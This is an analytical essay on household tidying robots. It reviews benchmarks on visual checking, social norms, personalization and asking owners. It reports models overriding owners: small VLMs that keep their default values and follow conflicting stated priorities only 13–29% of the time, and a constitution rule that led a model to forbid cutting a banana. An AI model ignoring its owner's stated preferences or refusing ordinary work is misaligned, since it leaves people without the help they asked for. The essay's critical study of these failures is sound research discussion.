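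A model can have the right photograph and still not examine it properly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a benchmark of 85 items that require more than a single glance at an image. Models have to count tangled loops, trace a path through a maze or find small differences between shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Letting the models write and run their own image-processing code raised their scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest.

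These scores are less worrying for a tidying robot than they seem. The benchmark's designers chose tasks whose answers no short description can capture, while the tidying loop depends on yes-or-no facts. A model that can't trace a maze may still easily recognize that a banana is half-eaten. The weakness would matter more if the robot had to work out which of several tangled cables is connected to the monitor. When models had to spot differences between panels, they also tended to answer "same" when unsure, and missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences. A robot with that bias could easily overlook a hairline crack in a cup.

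No scores for newer models seem to be available on either benchmark, but there is reason to expect they would do better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test where agents must gather information by interacting with unfamiliar surroundings, though without a camera or household objects. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The tidying loop keeps only the questions and their one-word answers from each round, so a rerun with a current model might benefit as much from better memory as from better vision.

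## Is a commonsense default what the household wants?

Better vision and memory would help a robot reproduce the annotators' answers, but the people who live with it may want something else. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* makes a fairly modest case for the default. Kwon and co-authors call it a prior, meaning what the robot assumes before it has any evidence about its owner. With a good prior, the robot can do something sensible without personal instructions, and it needs fewer of them when the owner does give some.

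Suppose a desk holds twelve objects and the default suits the owner for ten of them. The owner then only has to correct the other two, rather than explain what to do with all twelve. That would save real effort, although none of the experiments compared how many instructions an owner has to give with and without the default. The benefit also depends on mistakes being easy to undo. Anyone can take a mug back out of a cupboard, but a thousand-piece model car takes hours to rebuild and a discarded note may be gone for good, so a default that is usually right may be good enough for putting things away but not for throwing them out.

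### Whose common sense is it?

The correct answers in MessySurfaces came from 350 fluent English speakers in the US or UK, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants. Five of them judged each desk from photographs of a stranger's belongings. The 51 people who took the photographs presumably owned many of the objects, but the benchmark doesn't include what they wanted done with them.

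"Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning" reports that the annotators agreed with each other 67% of the time on average, but it doesn't define this figure. If it is the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer, a robot that always gave that answer would have disappointed one annotator in three. If it is the share of pairs of annotators who agreed, the same robot would have disappointed roughly one in five.

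Some of this disagreement has causes other than values. Each option paired a state of the object with an action, so two people with identical standards could choose differently because one saw a stain in the cup and the other didn't. The annotators had also just answered the LLM's follow-up questions about the object, and a question about dust may have made some of them more likely to choose cleaning.

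A majority label is still the best single guess about a home you know nothing about. But it will be wrong more often in some homes than in others, which an average accuracy doesn't show. Someone who doesn't mind dust will disagree with the robot about the keyboard, the mouse and most of the shelves, while a neighbor with more typical standards will rarely have to correct it.

Written rules are another possible source of defaults. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models to write rules from images of risky scenes. They then put the list of rules, called a constitution, into the prompt of a model that judges a robot's instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's judgments of which instructions were undesirable 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the one that ranked highest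 overall. Most of these rules concern safety, where the right answer seldom depends on whose home it is, since nobody wants a soft toy on a hot stove. Taking the Lego car apart is safe, but whether it is appropriate depends on the owner. One generated constitution includes a rule to respect people's property, which would protect the car, and another to obtain consent before any action, which would require the robot to ask about every cup. In a live demonstration, a rule about fragile items led the model to forbid cutting a banana. Sermanet and co-authors don't recommend a universal constitution. They expect people to edit the rules for their own setting.

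### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can know what most people would consider appropriate and still not do it. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal that the model could reach with or without breaking a social norm. In one type of scene, for example, a friend wants help finding a ball, and the ball is in somebody's bedroom. With no mention of norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. The researchers then added different kinds of information to the prompt and measured how often the models followed the norm:

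| Information added | Three models | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 21.6% |
| A broad reminder, such as to respect privacy | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 70.4% |
| A description of the relevant facts | not tested | 67.1% |
| Five general norms from a database | not tested | 24.5% |

The last two rows support the tidying loop's approach. General norms barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, while a description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule itself. This suggests that the model had already learned the norms but often failed to detect the facts that made one of them relevant. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm they were testing, and some descriptions are close to hints. The one for the bedroom scenes, for example, includes advice to consider whether to go in.

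The unprompted score of 24.7% probably makes the tidying loop look worse than it is, because the loop's prompt already gives the goal as tidying in a socially appropriate manner, which is more like the broad reminder. Some of the norms are also debatable. Without prompting, none of the models washed the dish after eating bread from it, and the benchmark counts this as a violation every time. Many households would happily leave the dish until evening. Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms are not culturally universal.

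### A personalization test with one participant

Kwon and co-authors suspected that differences in taste explained some of the human oracle's mistakes, and they ran a small test of this idea. They took nine questions on which the human oracle and the tidying loop had chosen the same wrong answer, where "wrong" means different from the annotators' majority. One participant then considered whether a missing preference could explain each mistake and, if so, what the preference might be. The participant supplied a preference for eight questions and put the ninth, about some papers, down to plain error. The authors used one of the eight, about a tablet, to tune the prompt, which left seven for the test:

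| Object | The loop's choice | The majority's choice | Preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Wash and dry it | Leave it | Leave cups that don't look dirty |
| Controller | Clean it | Leave it | Some dust is acceptable |
| Two keyboards and a mouse | Leave them | Clean them | No sign of dirt is acceptable |
| Lamp | Turn it on if needed | Set it upright, turned off | Keep the light off |
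| Candle | Trim the wick | Leave it untrimmed | A long wick doesn't matter |

The authors report an average improvement of 86% when the preferences were added to GPT-4's prompt, which fits six correct answers out of seven. (The main text mentions eight questions, but one was for tuning, according to the appendix.) GPT-4 had scored zero without the preferences because the authors selected only questions it got wrong, so adding them could not lower its score. They don't report whether the same preferences would have made correct answers wrong.

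Some of the preferences also nearly state the answer. The loop had chosen to turn the lamp on if needed, and the participant's preference was "It's better to keep the light off!" The candle prompt begins with "Don't trim the wick", which rules out the LLM's earlier choice before giving any reason.

A single owner is unlikely to have all these preferences, which allow dust on the controller but no sign of dirt on the keyboards. A person could hold both views, perhaps from typing all day, but the participant worded each as a rule about objects in general. The preferences are best understood as explanations of the majority's choices. The robot therefore scored higher for moving closer to what most strangers had chosen, which is an odd way to measure personalization.

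The test shows that GPT-4 can usually follow a preference once someone has stated it, but not that the robot can discover one. A better test would have been to ask each photographer about some of the objects on the desk, then check whether the robot made better choices about the rest.

### When the owner disagrees with the default

Some models have difficulty even following a stated preference. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, built a benchmark of 8,707 synthetic household images with 59,612 possible actions, each labeled with the value it prioritizes. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, and the robot can either clean the floor or comfort her. They tested ten VLMs used in robotics, most of them with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. When the models chose the action that seemed most appropriate, they tended to favor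 safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave privacy a low priority.

Han and co-authors then instructed each model to prioritize a particular value. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Random guessing would have achieved about 20%. The models did poorly on the conflicting instructions partly because they misjudged which value an action served. But even when they identified the value correctly, they followed these instructions only 16% to 29% of the time.

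This result is much worse than six out of seven, but the tests differ in several ways. "Prioritize privacy" is a vaguer instruction than "keep the light off", and GPT-4 was probably much larger than any of the ten VLMs. LLMs also wrote the scenarios, the reactions of the people in them and the value labels, so some of the choices marked wrong may be defensible. The labels can't be mostly noise, though, because Han and colleagues trained one of the 2-billion-parameter models on part of the dataset and raised its score on conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. Small models can evidently learn to override a default. Without such training, a robot may keep following the default when its owner states an unusual preference, which is when stating a preference matters.

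### Learning from examples and from the home itself

An owner can also show the robot a preference. One person may store shirts in a drawer and another on a shelf. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that learns where a particular person keeps things. The owner gives a few examples of where objects go, and an LLM summarizes them as general rules, which it uses to place objects it has no example for. On their benchmark, they report 91.2% accuracy with the summaries and 78.5% with the examples alone. A condition labeled "Commonsense", apparently the LLM without any examples, scored 45.6%. In real-world tests, the robot put away 85% of the objects.

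A handful of examples therefore doubled the accuracy of the default. The difference would probably be smaller for a question like whether to wash a cup, because where people store things is unusually arbitrary. But the method carries a preference over from one object to another, which the personalization test left out.

Anca Dragan, one of the authors of the tidying paper, had earlier worked with Rohin Shah and others on learning preferences without any examples. Their paper, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For each reward function R that a person might have, the robot estimates how likely the present state s₀ would be if someone with that reward function had been acting there:

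P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(h | R), summed over every history h that ends in s₀

The robot then favors the reward functions that make the present state likely. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. The robot may not be able to tell from the same room whether they mind walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

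This explains why a finished model car is evidence of its owner's wishes. Someone who didn't care about the car would be unlikely to spend hours assembling it and then keep it intact on a busy desk. The tidying LLM can roughly make this inference by reasoning that a car somebody built should stay on display. But it can't use the rest of the desk in the same way, because it chooses each action from the questions and answers about one object. A spotless keyboard might indicate how the owner feels about a dusty mouse, but the LLM doesn't have that information when it decides what to do with the mouse.

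Adding up every possible history is feasible only in very simple simulated worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained models to simulate a person's actions backward in time. They recovered a skill for a simulated robot from a single state, which is still far from inferring what someone wants from a cluttered desk.

The robot also has to work out what its owner wants changed, and better simulation won't remove that difficulty. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe chores as ways in which people want their house to be different from how it is now. A request to tidy therefore means that the owner wants part of the present state changed, but it doesn't specify which part. Dust is a hard case because it settles on the keyboard whether the owner doesn't mind it or hates it and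 bought a robot for that reason.

### Looking or asking

A robot can take a close-up to see how much dust is on the keyboard, but only the owner can say whether the dust matters. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, built a system around this distinction for a robot arm that has to identify the object a user wants. At each step, a VLM chooses whether to take another view, ask the user a question or commit to an object. It should take another view when the missing information is physically there but out of sight, such as the label on the far side of a box, and ask a question when the robot can see the options well enough but doesn't know what the user wants.

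Liu and Yang tried four methods on nine scenes, for a total of 36 trials. Their method identified the right object in all nine scenes, while a method that chose from the first view succeeded in two. Two methods that could ask questions but not move the camera succeeded in seven each, failing only in the two scenes where the requested medicine was outside the camera's view. In one they asked about the wrong boxes, and in the other they picked a visible box without asking. In another scene, three boxes of medicine were in view and the user hadn't specified which one to fetch. The robot moved its camera to read the names, listed them and asked which one to fetch. The user wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems, which the robot couldn't have learned from a photograph.

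In five of the six scenes where looking alone was enough, asking a single question was also enough. In one of these scenes, the robot took 16 new views to find the volume marker on a book. One trial per scene and method is too few to show how often a robot should ask, especially when the user is cooperative. But the 16 views show that looking can take considerable effort. It can also reduce the household's privacy, since repeated close-ups of a desk may include letters and prescriptions.

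Liu and Yang excluded cases that a model could settle partly from general knowledge, and suggest treating such knowledge as a third source of information. The tidying loop, by contrast, combines looking with general knowledge but can't ask the owner anything. Kwon and co-authors concede that a robot should sometimes ask, but don't propose a way to decide when.

A simple rule would compare the costs. If p is the probability that the default is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of interrupting the owner, the robot should ask when

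p × L > c

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a sheet of paper on its way to the trash holds ten hours of work. The expected loss is 12 minutes, which easily justifies a ten-second question. Leaving the paper on the desk does almost no harm, so the robot could do that without asking. For the dusty keyboard, p may be as high as a third, but a wrong choice does so little harm that the robot might as well act. The loop estimates neither p nor L, although disagreement among annotators would be a reasonable first guess at p.

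The half-eaten banana from the robot experiment shows what the loop misses by leaving out the owner. In the third round, the LLM's reasoning was that a browning banana might need to be eaten soon or "used in a recipe". The obvious next step would be to ask the owner, but the prompt allows only questions that a photograph can answer, so the LLM's question was whether the banana was starting to brown. InstructBLIP's answer was yes. Only the question and that answer went into the context, so the browning went from a possible reason to keep the banana to a reason to throw it away.
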